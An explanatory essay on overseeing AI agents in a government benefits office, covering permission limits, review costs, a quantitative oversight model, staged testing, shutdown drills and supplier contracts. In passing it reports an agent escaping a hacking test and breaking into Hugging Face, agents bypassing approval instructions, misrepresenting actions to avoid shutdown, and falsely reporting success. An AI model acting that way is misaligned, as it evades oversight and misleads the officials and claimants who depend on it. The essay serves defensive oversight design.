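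His more useful suggestion is an "authority statement" for every agent an agency buys. It would list the agent's credentials, its access to networks and data, whether it can run code or contact outsiders, and what it can do without approval. Contracting officers and chief information officers would have to approve any increase in the agent's authority. The benefits office could attach its one-page permission policy to the contract so that a supplier couldn't add a tool in an update without asking.

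### When one safeguard could be enough

The six agencies advise against relying on any single security mechanism. This is sensible for dangerous actions, but a second safeguard on a harmless action may only add cost.

Permission limits alone are enough if the office could tolerate the agent getting every case wrong, as fast as its limits allow, until someone would normally notice. Reading one assigned file at a time passes this test, provided the agent can't send what it reads outside the office. Requesting documents fails because, at the cap of 60 requests an hour, the agent could send 2,400 wrong letters in a 40-hour week. If each letter did £10 worth of harm, the total would be £24,000.

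The limits must also hold every time, because an agent can retry a blocked action many times. In July 2026 an AI agent escaped from a test of its hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company counted roughly 17,600 actions by the attacker, many of which failed, according to FedScoop. A filter that stops 99 per cent of forbidden requests has a 95 per cent chance of letting at least one through in 300 independent attempts. IMDA therefore prefers fixed technical limits, such as blocking a tool outright, over instructions telling the agent not to use it.

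An IMDA case study describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, limits its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer, and the agent never sees salaries or account numbers. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits. The cap limits how much the company can lose, but the agent could still accept a false expense claim that fits under the cap.

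Monitoring alone is enough if staff can fully reverse the harm and few errors build up before they notice:

errors before detection = actions per day × error rate × days of delay

Suppose the benefits agent corrects 50 misspelt street names a day, gets 2 per cent wrong, and staff check the changes every ten working days. About ten errors would build up between checks, and staff could restore the old spellings in minutes. Even if a faulty update spoiled all 500 corrections, the damage would be manageable. Periodic checks are not enough for changes to bank details, even at the shortest realistic interval, because money sent to the wrong account may be gone soon after payday.

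Dayos, a Singapore software company, uses similar reasoning for its internal IT requests. According to IMDA's case study, an agent handles 60 per cent of them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. The company considers all the agent's actions reversible, but some of the requests are for access to systems, and withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone read in the meantime. Dayos doesn't rely on monitoring alone, because the person who asked for help also confirms the agent's proposal.

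Review alone could be enough if the volume is low and reviewers have time and independent evidence. As the earlier staffing figures showed, reviewers can find that time much more easily for suspensions than for thousands of routine letters. Independent evidence means something the agent did not produce, such as the claimant's letter or a phone call to her employer. IMDA suggests showing reviewers a confidence score, but a score from the agent isn't independent and could reassure an official when the agent is wrong.

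In practice, both review and monitoring need a permission limit to work. For review, software has to hold an action until the official approves it, and the agent must have no other way to carry it out. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, IMDA recommends enforcing approval in the system where possible, since agents may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask. Monitoring needs a log that the agent cannot edit. Only permission limits can work without the other two safeguards, and the Canadian guide would require monitoring even then.

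### What review costs and what it saves

Review saves more than it costs if:

catch rate × error rate × harm per error > cost of reviewing one case

The monthly figures below are invented, and they describe a busier office than the weekly figures used so far.

| | Document requests | Changes to bank details | Payment suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% | 1% |
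| Harm per error | £10 | £1,500 | £8,000 |
| Monthly harm without review | £2,000 | £15,000 | £24,000 |
| Review cost per case | £3 | £4 | £20 |
| Monthly cost of review | £30,000 | £8,000 | £6,000 |
| Catch rate at which review breaks even | None | 53% | 25% |

For document requests, human review would cost £30,000 and prevent only £2,000 of harm, even if officials caught every error. Even with every error caught, review would break even only if each wrong letter did £150 of harm.

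This result depends on the estimate of £10 harm per letter, which covers little more than the claimant's wasted time. In an earlier example, one in twenty people who received a wrong request missed a deadline and lost a payment. If losing a payment that way does as much harm as a wrongful suspension, the average harm rises to about £410 a letter and the monthly total to £82,000. Reviewing every letter would then be worth the money even if reviewers caught only 40 per cent of the errors.

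Checking the files of people who miss the deadline would be cheaper. If 500 claims a month are about to close and each check costs £10, the office spends £5,000 a month.

The policy described earlier gives the agent no tool for changing bank details. If one were added, reviewing the changes would cost £8,000. Review would prevent £10,500 of harm at a 70 per cent catch rate, but only £6,000 at 40 per cent, which is less than it costs.

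A manager might conclude from the lower figure that the office should drop the review. But the office can also leave the work to caseworkers. Suppose they take £5 worth of time over each change and get one in a thousand wrong. Leaving aside the agent's running costs, the monthly totals are:

| Arrangement | Staff cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | £0 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
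| Agent with review, 70% caught | £8,000 | £4,500 | £12,500 |
| Agent with review, 40% caught | £8,000 | £9,000 | £17,000 |
| Caseworkers | £10,000 | £3,000 | £13,000 |

If officials catch only 40 per cent of the errors, the office should not give the agent the tool. If they catch 70 per cent, the agent is slightly cheaper than the caseworkers. But if officials also wrongly refuse 5 per cent of correct changes and each delay does £10 of harm, the agent's cost rises by about £1,000 and the caseworkers become cheaper.

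Adding another safeguard can affect whether reviewing every change is worth the cost. Suppose the office sends a text message to the claimant's existing phone number before each change, at 10p a message, and this exposes half the errors, reducing the remaining harm to £7,500. Reviewing every change at a 70 per cent catch rate would now prevent only £5,250 of harm, less than the review costs. Officials could instead review only the changes that claimants haven't confirmed. If there are 600 of these, containing all the remaining errors, the review costs £2,400, less than the harm it prevents. The agent must not be able to change the phone number first, or the message could go to a thief.

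On these figures, careful review of suspensions is worth its cost. At a 70 per cent catch rate, it prevents £16,800 of harm for £6,000, but about 11 households a year would still wrongly lose their payments.

The office therefore lets the agent recommend a suspension but not carry it out. An official has to study the whole file in any case, so letting the agent stop the payment would save her little work. It would also mean that a faulty update or a hidden instruction could make the agent wrongly suspend all 300 payments, causing £2.4 million of harm. Without the power to stop payments, the agent can't do this, though an inattentive official could still accept its bad recommendations one at a time.

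### What the money leaves out

Claimants bear most of the harm from a wrongful suspension, so the harm figures have to include their late fees, debt and time, even though none of these appear in the office's budget. If the office counted only its own costs, it might value a wrongful suspension at a few hours of staff time, since it owed the payment anyway, and the review it pays for would look like waste.

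Averaging also treats very different harms as interchangeable. On these figures, one wrongful suspension equals 800 unnecessary requests for documents, even though a suspension could leave a family facing eviction. The office should therefore first decide the worst outcome it will accept for one person, then compare costs only among the arrangements that stay within that limit.

If the law requires a person to decide, an agency can't skip that step to save money. Even the safeguards the law requires may be too weak for an action that could leave someone homeless.

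Finally, the calculation assumes a steady error rate. If a single fault spoiled all 2,000 changes to bank details in a month, the harm would be £3 million, or 200 times the normal monthly figure. A one-in-200 chance of such a month would roughly double the expected harm. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small chance for a new agent, which is a good reason to cap how many changes it can make before someone checks them.

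### Why catch rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose an official catches 70 of every 100 errors and an automated monitor catches 80. It is tempting to multiply the shares they miss, 0.3 × 0.2, and conclude that only six errors get past both. The correct calculation is:

share missed by both = share the official misses × share of those that the monitor also misses

The second number is 0.2 only if the monitor is as good at finding errors the official missed as it is at finding other errors. Often it won't be, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Based on the two catch rates alone, the number of errors that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

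Suppose 15 of the 100 errors come from a false summary that both the official and the monitor rely on, so neither can detect them. Even if the two work independently on the other 85, about 16 of the 100 get through. The office would catch about 84 per cent of errors while believing it caught 94 per cent.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows this effect. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16, given their overall refusal rate of 13.6 per cent.

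In the benefits office, a reviewer and a monitor could miss the same error because both read the agent's summary instead of the letter, or because both apply an office rule that is wrong, such as Robodebt's income averaging. The reviewer may also look less carefully at a case that the monitor has passed.

The same calculation applies to approval by several agents. If three agents each miss 20 per cent of errors and their mistakes are independent, requiring all three to approve would let through 0.8 per cent of errors. Three copies of the same model reading the same misleading letter could let through nearly 20 per cent. The six agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate stakes, but warn that one agent's invented facts can spread to others that accept them as true.

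Using different kinds of checks helps only if they don't rely on the same faulty source. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in another IMDA case study, built an agent that answers security questionnaires. A second model and a set of numerical measures both check whether each answer fits the documents the agent found. Early in development, the agent gave wrong answers because some documents had expired. Comparing those answers with the documents wouldn't reveal the error, because they would match. The company instead recorded each document's version and expiry date so that ordinary software could select the current one.

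Similarly, the benefits office should have someone check a fact before several later steps depend on it. If the agent misreads a rent, the same wrong figure will appear in the record, the new award and the letter to the claimant, so nobody will find the error by comparing them. The bank OCBC places one of its human checks at such a point. According to IMDA, its agents draft reports on the sources of customers' wealth, and a person reviews both the assessment of income documents and the finished report.

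### The Minimal Oversight model

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, June 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much review an AI system needs when it passes work between models, tools and human or automated reviewers.

Suppose the agent gets a share *s* of its actions right. Reviewers look at a share *r* of its actions and catch a share *c* of the errors they see. The share of actions that are right after review is:

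quality = s + (1 − s) × c × r

To reach a target *p*, the reviewers must look at no less than this share:

r = (p − s) ÷ ((1 − s) × c)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55 per cent of the time, the target accuracy is 80 per cent and reviewers catch 65 per cent of the errors in the work they check, so they must review at least 85 per cent of the agent's work. If the required share is above 100 per cent, no amount of review is enough. Azevedo concludes that the organisation should not delegate the task in that case until it has a better agent, better reviewers or a simpler task.

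The formula shows whether reviewing changes to bank details can make them accurate enough. The agent gets 99.5 per cent of the changes right, which means ten errors a month. If the office will accept four, its target is 99.8 per cent. To meet that target, officials who catch 70 per cent of the errors in the changes they review would have to review 86 per cent of all changes. If they catch only 40 per cent, they would have to review 150 per cent, which is impossible.

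Azevedo also points out that good reviewers can make an agent look better than it is, which he calls masking. He measures this by dividing quality after review by quality before it. In one example, review raises quality from 66.7 to 90 per cent, so the agent looks 35 per cent more competent than it is. The ratio is less informative when errors are rare. If officials catch seven of the ten wrong bank details, the ratio is only 1.004, even though dropping the review would more than triple the number of errors. The office should therefore record the number of errors both before and after review.

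The model has important limits, many of which Azevedo acknowledges. It assumes that the catch rate stays the same however much people review. If a larger workload cut the catch rate in his first example from 65 to 50 per cent, reviewing 85 per cent of the work would give a quality of 74 per cent, and the target of 80 per cent would be impossible to reach. An office could cause this by sending its officials more cases to review in response to errors.

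The model also treats every action as either right or wrong, and its quality target counts all errors equally, so a wrong suspension counts the same as a wrong letter. An office would therefore have to apply the formula separately to each action.

The estimate of *s* also needs care, because Azevedo's method can make it too low. He gradually discounts old evidence, and his numerical examples treat an agent with no recent evidence as having shown no competence. With his settings, an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 66.7 per cent. The bank details agent would score about 83 per cent instead of 99.5, and the formula would rule it out even if officials caught 70 per cent of errors.

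A further formula divides the work among types of task. The share of each type that the agent should handle under oversight is proportional to:

s × √(s × (1 − s))

The formula's value is highest when the agent is right 75 per cent of the time. It gives the agent about three times as large a share of that work as of work it gets right 99 per cent of the time. Azevedo attributes this to reviewers rarely finding errors where the agent is strong. That is a good reason to review such work less, but hardly one to give the agent less of it, so a benefits office shouldn't use this formula to hand out tasks.

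The model assumes that, given their inputs, different parts of the system make independent errors, though errors can pass from one step to the next. In one simulation, two branches of work depended on the same source and later joined. Their shared errors changed average quality by less than 1 per cent, but when the source failed, quality where they joined fell by 29 per cent. Azevedo advises correcting the shared source instead of adding checks at the end.

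He also estimates how long a system can run before a person must intervene, by dividing its spare quality by the rate at which quality declines. In a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items, the best achievable quality was 86 per cent and the target was 75. He subtracted a further 4.6 points for the complexity of the work, which left 6.4 points to spare. Quality declined by 1.2 points per period, so the system could run for about 5.3 periods. In his simulations, the method overestimated such times by about 20 per cent.

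Apart from that reconstruction, the tests used simulations built on the model's own assumptions, so they show that the mathematics is consistent but not that the model predicts errors in a real office. Azevedo also did not compare the model with other strong ways of allocating review. The formula for the minimum share is still a useful quick test of whether a plan is possible.

### A starting point for each level

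The table below combines the three safeguards for the benefits agent. An office would still have to adjust it to its own laws and figures.

| Severity | Permission limits | Human review | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: reading files, drafting letters | One assigned case at a time, with no way to send free text outside | None for reading; a caseworker reads each draft before using it | Log and occasional random checks |
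| Medium: checking and requesting documents, updating addresses, recommending decisions | Narrow tools, hourly caps and a delay before letters go out | An official approves new addresses, decides on each recommendation and checks every claim before it closes | Same-day alerts, complaints and random audits |
| High: changing bank details, suspending payments | The agent has no tool for the action and can only prepare it | An official decides from the original evidence | Audits of the official's decisions as well as the agent's proposals |

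Dayos similarly keeps its agent away from the most dangerous 10 per cent of IT requests, which include security changes, and will reconsider this only when it has tested better safeguards in real conditions. For the 30 per cent in the middle, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the solution. Dayos also considers whether people can realistically review each step. If a benefits office applies this test and finds that nobody has time to review a dangerous action, it should not give the agent the power to take that action.

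The choice also determines how much harm limited staff time can prevent. With 150 hours a month, specialists could give each of the 300 proposed suspensions half an hour. At a 70 per cent catch rate, they would prevent £16,800 of harm. If they spent the same hours approving document requests at three minutes each, they would cover 3,000 of the 10,000 letters and prevent £420 of harm.

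## Testing an agent, widening its authority and stopping it

The calculations so far use invented error rates. An office needs real ones before it lets an agent act alone, and it can collect them by giving the agent authority in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence gradually and rolling them back after failures, but they don't say how much evidence is enough for each step.

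### Four stages

For example, the benefits agent could go through four stages in taking over the standard letters that ask claimants for documents. In the first stage, it receives a copy of each case and its proposals go into a test file, while a caseworker handles the case as usual without seeing the proposals. In the second, the agent drafts letters, which caseworkers send from their own accounts. In the third, it has a tool for sending letters, but the system holds each one until a caseworker approves it. In the fourth, it sends letters without waiting for approval, within the hourly cap, and staff monitor it.

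In the table, a serious error is one that could cost a claimant money or disclose her personal data. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Event that moves the agent back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beside staff, without effect | No serious error in 3,000 random cases, no more unnecessary requests than caseworkers make, and no successful test attack | A serious error restarts the count |
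| 2. Draft only | Four weeks without a serious error in a draft, counted before caseworkers correct it | A serious error in a draft returns it to stage 1 |
| 3. Act with approval | Another 3,000 cases without a serious error before review, no unexpected changes in other systems, and a successful recovery drill | A serious error reaches a claimant, or reviewers miss too many planted errors: back to stage 2 |
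| 4. Act under monitoring | Random audits must keep confirming the error rate | A serious error or a failed drill returns it to stage 3, and a new model version to stage 1 |

When the agent and the caseworker disagree in the first stage, a second official should decide who was right without knowing which answer came from the agent. Caseworkers make mistakes too, and the office needs their error rate for comparison. The first stage can't show how claimants respond to the agent's letters, because no claimant receives them. The third stage tests whether the sending tool works properly and has no side effects, which the second stage can't test.

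Each action moves through the stages separately. Recommendations to suspend a payment will stay at the second stage, because the office has decided never to give the agent a tool for suspending payments. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working autonomously.

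The office should write down the events in the last column before it starts, because after six months of shorter queues, managers will find reasons to treat a serious error as an exception. It also helps if moving the agent back a stage is easier than moving it forward. For example, any caseworker could move it back, while moving it forward would require both its owner and the security officer.

### What a clean record proves

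Suppose the agent handles *n* cases without a serious error, and its true rate of serious errors is *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The office wants the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce that record, and by convention it stops where the chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

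p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 clean cases, the office can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 0.1 per cent. A common formula for the margin of error gives zero when every run succeeds, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that this doesn't establish a true success rate of 100 per cent. At 2,000 letters a week, a rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean two serious errors a week, or 104 a year.

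Rare actions take much longer to test. The agent recommends about 40 suspensions a week, so 3,000 would take 75 weeks. After a 12-week trial with 480 cases and no errors, the office could only say that the error rate was probably below 0.6 per cent. By the time it had 3,000 cases, the supplier might well have replaced the model.

One serious error raises the upper limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 cases. The office would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no second error, to support a rate below 0.1 per cent.

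The test can also fail good agents. One with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. Making small changes and repeating the trial until a run is clean raises the chance that an agent passes by luck. An agent whose true rate is exactly 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing one trial and a 23 per cent chance of passing at least one of five. The office should choose the sample size in advance and report the failed trials along with the successful one.

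### Repeated runs in published tests

A trial of 3,000 cases normally tests each case once, but an agent may handle the same letter differently next time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, using 507 simulated office tasks such as processing a refund, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to a system. The agent talked to a simulated user and used tools, and software then checked the records for wrong, missing and unwanted changes. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

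The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5 per cent of tasks. For Kimi-K3, the best model with openly available weights, the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 per cent.

If Claude Opus 5's chance of success had been 66.5 per cent on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row (0.665^20 is about 0.03 per cent). It must therefore be dependable on some tasks and poor on others. So a benefits office can run each type of case several times during the first stage, then widen the agent's authority only for the types it handles correctly every time.

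In about 80 per cent of the failures, averaged across models, the agents did not recover from a problem such as a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10 per cent they changed the records wrongly, sometimes while reporting success. The office should therefore check the record itself before counting a case as correct, even when the agent reports success.

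Results also varied across repeated attempts in *Bank-World* (2026), which gave four models 25 banking tasks in two settings, with eight attempts at each task. The best combination of model and setting passed every attempt on eight tasks, some attempts on 12 and none on five.

Reliability improved slowly, at least until mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released over about 24 months, five times per task on a general assistant test and a customer service test. Accuracy rose substantially, but reliability rose only a little. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning affected many models' results, although most models performed well despite artificial technical faults. Their tolerance of faults seems to conflict with the failures that Li and colleagues describe, but those also included refused steps and unsuccessful searches. Before trusting the benefits agent, the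 office should test it on the same cases with the instruction worded in several ways.

The closest test to a benefits office is part of *CXBench* (2026). In its government benefits tasks, agents reached the right outcome in 84.3 per cent of runs, but they also followed the required process in only 4.3 per cent. That gap matters in government, where skipping a step can make a correct decision unlawful. The exact figure deserves less weight, because the process scores relied heavily on an AI judge. Across all domains, 466 runs had the right outcome but failed on process, and 329 of them failed solely on the AI judge's verdict. The scoring rules also had a large effect. In a comparison of two ways of submitting work, the share passing on both outcome and process was 20.8 per cent with the first method and 0.8 per cent with the second. When the researchers removed checks specific to the second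 method, its share rose to 18.3 per cent.

Vague instructions can also leave work undone. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models, mostly older or smaller ones, as agents in four simulated workplaces: a city budget round, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a waterway monitoring programme. With open-ended instructions, the agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced any work in only 18.7 per cent. When told to write a summary of the files, they produced something in 86 per cent of runs but read the main records in only half. The agents rarely tried to exceed their limits, so for these models the more immediate risks were missing work and documents that contradicted the records.

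*HoosierHelp* (2026) tested seven models on finding social services for simulated users. Their performance fell sharply when a request contradicted itself or could not be met at first. A benefits office gets many such requests, so testing an agent only on straightforward applications would overstate how well it will perform.

No published test can replace one that an office runs itself. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) used an AI-assisted process to examine 1,304 papers on agent tests. None met all its criteria, which include realistic public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness. Kozachek and Srivastava have released their method so that an institution can run it on its own records before buying an agent.

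The office also needs correct answers to compare the agent's results with. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Two officials should agree on the right result for each test case before the agent sees it.

### When an old record no longer applies

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the tested cases resemble future ones, that each is an independent test, that the checkers notice every error and that the agent stays the same.

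Rare types of case break the first assumption. If 2 per cent of claimants have irregular hours, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 60 of them. Even if the agent gets all 60 right, its error rate for that group could still be about 5 per cent. The office could add 300 cases from each group it worries about. If the agent got all of those right, the upper limit on its error rate for each group would fall to 1 per cent. Near-identical cases break the second assumption. If 500 tenants of one landlord send in the same notice of a rent increase, handling them all correctly is closer to passing one test than 500.

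Hostile input is harder to test for, because an attacker chooses it. Testing an agent on 3,000 honest letters doesn't show how it responds to a hidden instruction. The Government of Canada therefore recommends testing with adversarial material as well as realistic edge cases. If 300 attacks of one kind all fail, attacks of that kind probably succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, but an attacker can invent another kind. Passing these tests therefore supports moving an agent forward but never justifies loosening its permission limits.

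A new model version can be worse at the office's work even if it is better in general. In the tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4 per cent of attempts, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 61.9 per cent and the still newer GPT-6 Astra in 58.3 per cent. The drop from GPT-5.4 to Sol could be due to chance, but on the car insurance tasks the rate fell from 62.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 46.6 per cent for Astra. All the models worked with the same prompts, which may have suited some of them better than others, but an office that changes the model and keeps its old instructions also runs the new model on prompts that may not suit it.

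Sometimes a customer has to change models because the provider withdraws the old one. During the study by Kozachek and Srivastava, their provider stopped offering Claude Sonnet 4, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last set of runs. In those runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far more useful work than the other models, but it also wrote documents that contradicted the records 35 per cent of the time.

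After a model change, the agent should go back to the first stage. The office can save time by running the new version on stored cases with known answers, including every case the old version got wrong. The office should withhold some of these cases from the people who adjust the agent's instructions, or they will gradually tune the agent to the test.

Adding a tool also changes the agent, which can now choose differently in cases it used to handle well. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* calls for Australian agencies to check whether an agent picks the right tool and passes it accurate values, and to validate the agent again periodically. Retesting only the new tool would miss cases in which the agent uses it instead of an old one. If parliament changes the housing rules, answers that were correct last month may now be wrong, so the stored test cases need updating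 too.

### A pilot that grew despite its results

No government appears to have published an account of an AI agent pilot that it widened, narrowed or stopped because of the results. The UK government plans to follow "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which it builds a prototype over six to twelve months and evaluates the project before each new stage. It promises to proceed only if the technology is safe and reliable, but doesn't specify in its announcement what result would lead it to stop the project.

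Robodebt used fixed rules, but it is a documented case of officials expanding a public-sector pilot when they should have stopped it. Only 40 per cent of people responded in its 2015 pilots, which should have warned the department that it would calculate many debts without hearing from the recipient. If the department had required a response rate of, say, 90 per cent before it sent more letters, it would have had to end or redesign the scheme.

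### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

The Government of Canada wants every agent to have an external mechanism that can pause and disable it. Telling the agent to stop works only if the model complies, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. In the benefits office, fully stopping and repairing the agent would take five steps.

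1. Pause. The duty officer blocks the agent's account in the central service that approves its requests, so the benefits system refuses the next one. She also holds the print queue, because letters already in it no longer depend on the agent.
2. Revoke credentials. The security officer cancels the agent's tokens and keys, including any that the supplier holds or that the agent passed to other agents. Staff keep the log and the agent's stored memory for the investigation.
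3. Find the cases. Staff use the log to list everything the agent did since the fault began, not only the cases in which someone complained.
4. Reverse the actions. Staff restore each wrong entry separately. Restoring last night's backup of the whole database would be quicker, but it would erase everything that caseworkers have entered since.
5. Tell people. The office explains what went wrong, what it has corrected and whether the claimant needs to do anything. It extends any deadline the error affected and phones people who may have lost money.

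The agent itself also needs repair. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends being able to restore the last known safe state, which for an agent means an earlier combination of model, instructions and tools. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the office can't restore that state, but it can move the agent back to drafting, or keep it switched off until the replacement has passed its tests.

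### A drill with numbers

Canada's guide suggests measuring how well these arrangements work by time to pause, time to fix and number of affected cases. It doesn't define these measures further, so the office has to decide when to start timing the pause and the fix.

Suppose the office plants a fault in a test copy of its systems. At 9 am on Monday, an update makes the agent ask one in five recipients for a document they have already sent. The agent writes 50 letters an hour from 9 am to 5 pm, and the office posts them at 5 pm. A caseworker reports the problem at 11 am on Tuesday, and the duty officer stops the agent at 11.30.

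By then the agent has written 525 letters. The 400 from Monday have been posted, and the 125 from Tuesday are still in the queue. Five caseworkers check all 525 cases at three minutes each, which takes five and a quarter hours. They find 105 wrong letters. They delete the 25 that are still in the queue and spend ten minutes on each of the other 80, apologising and extending the deadline. They finish at about 11.25 on Wednesday.

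| Measure | From the first report | From the start of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Time to pause | 30 minutes | 26.5 hours |
| Time to fix | About 24.5 hours | About 50.5 hours |
| Cases affected | 525 to check | 105 wrong, 80 of them already posted |

Most of the damage happened before anyone pressed the switch, though the office's response would look quick if it recorded only the first column. Cutting the time to pause from 30 minutes to five would have saved about 21 letters, none of which had been posted. Noticing the fault at 11 am on Monday would have kept all 400 of Monday's letters from being posted unchecked. The office should therefore pay for a same-day alert before a faster switch.

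The drill should also include the work that piles up during a pause. If a caseworker needs five minutes to write a letter by hand, 400 letters a day would take about 33 hours, the work of more than four people. An office that has moved those people elsewhere will hesitate to stop the agent even when it should. Some drills should take place while the agent's owner is on holiday, to find out whether anyone else knows how to stop it.

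### Owners who leave and staff who forget

Under the Government of Canada's guide, an agent's named owner remains accountable even when the agent acts within its approved permissions, and she needs a delegate for absences. Reassigning the agent when its owner leaves doesn't ensure the new owner understands it. A sensible handover would cover the severity ratings, test results, known faults and temporary exceptions, and the new owner would lead a stop drill in her first month. Naming someone as owner is fair only if she can stop the agent without asking the managers who want it to keep running.

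When the office no longer needs the agent, someone has to remove its access and archive its records. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that an agent may keep its access and continue to act if nobody shuts it down properly.

Staff can lose the skill to check the agent even when it works well. Canada's guide warns that employees who hand over too many decisions may become less practised and slower to notice when something is wrong. The problem is harder for new caseworkers, who may never have done the work by hand. The office could have ten caseworkers each handle ten cases a week from start to finish, without seeing the agent's answer. Those 100 cases are 5 per cent of the weekly 2,000, and the office can also use the results for the manual comparisons in its audits. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, so the office should track whether its staff still catch planted errors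 as often as they did a year earlier.

### What to require from suppliers

Many of these arrangements depend on an outside company. The Digital Transformation Agency requires Australian agencies to assign responsibility for decisions that result from agentic systems, and suggests clearly defining accountability with third parties. Three contract terms would cover most of what the benefits office needs.

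The first is access to logs. The supplier should provide complete records in a form the office can read without the supplier's software, for as long as claimants can appeal, even if the contract has ended. Otherwise, changing suppliers could leave the office unable to explain a past decision.

The office also needs advance notice of changes to the model, the supplier's built-in instructions or the tools, and the notice period should be longer than a full retest. Repeating the stages takes at least seven weeks on the figures above, with a week and a half for each set of 3,000 letters and four weeks of drafting. Ninety days' notice would leave some time to fix problems the tests reveal. The contract should let the office stay on the old version throughout that period.

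Finally, the supplier should report incidents quickly, including those at other customers that involve the same model or tool. To prevent a delay like OpenAI's after the Medicare intrusion, the contract can require the supplier to send a first report to a named, on-duty contact within, say, 24 hours of reasonably suspecting an incident, with details to follow.

A small office may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI company, though several agencies could negotiate together. The office could also run a model with openly available weights on government computers. The supplier then can't change or withdraw the version in use, and the office holds all the logs. But the office may have to accept a less reliable agent, since Kimi-K3 succeeded on all 20 attempts for far fewer tasks than Claude Opus 5 did.
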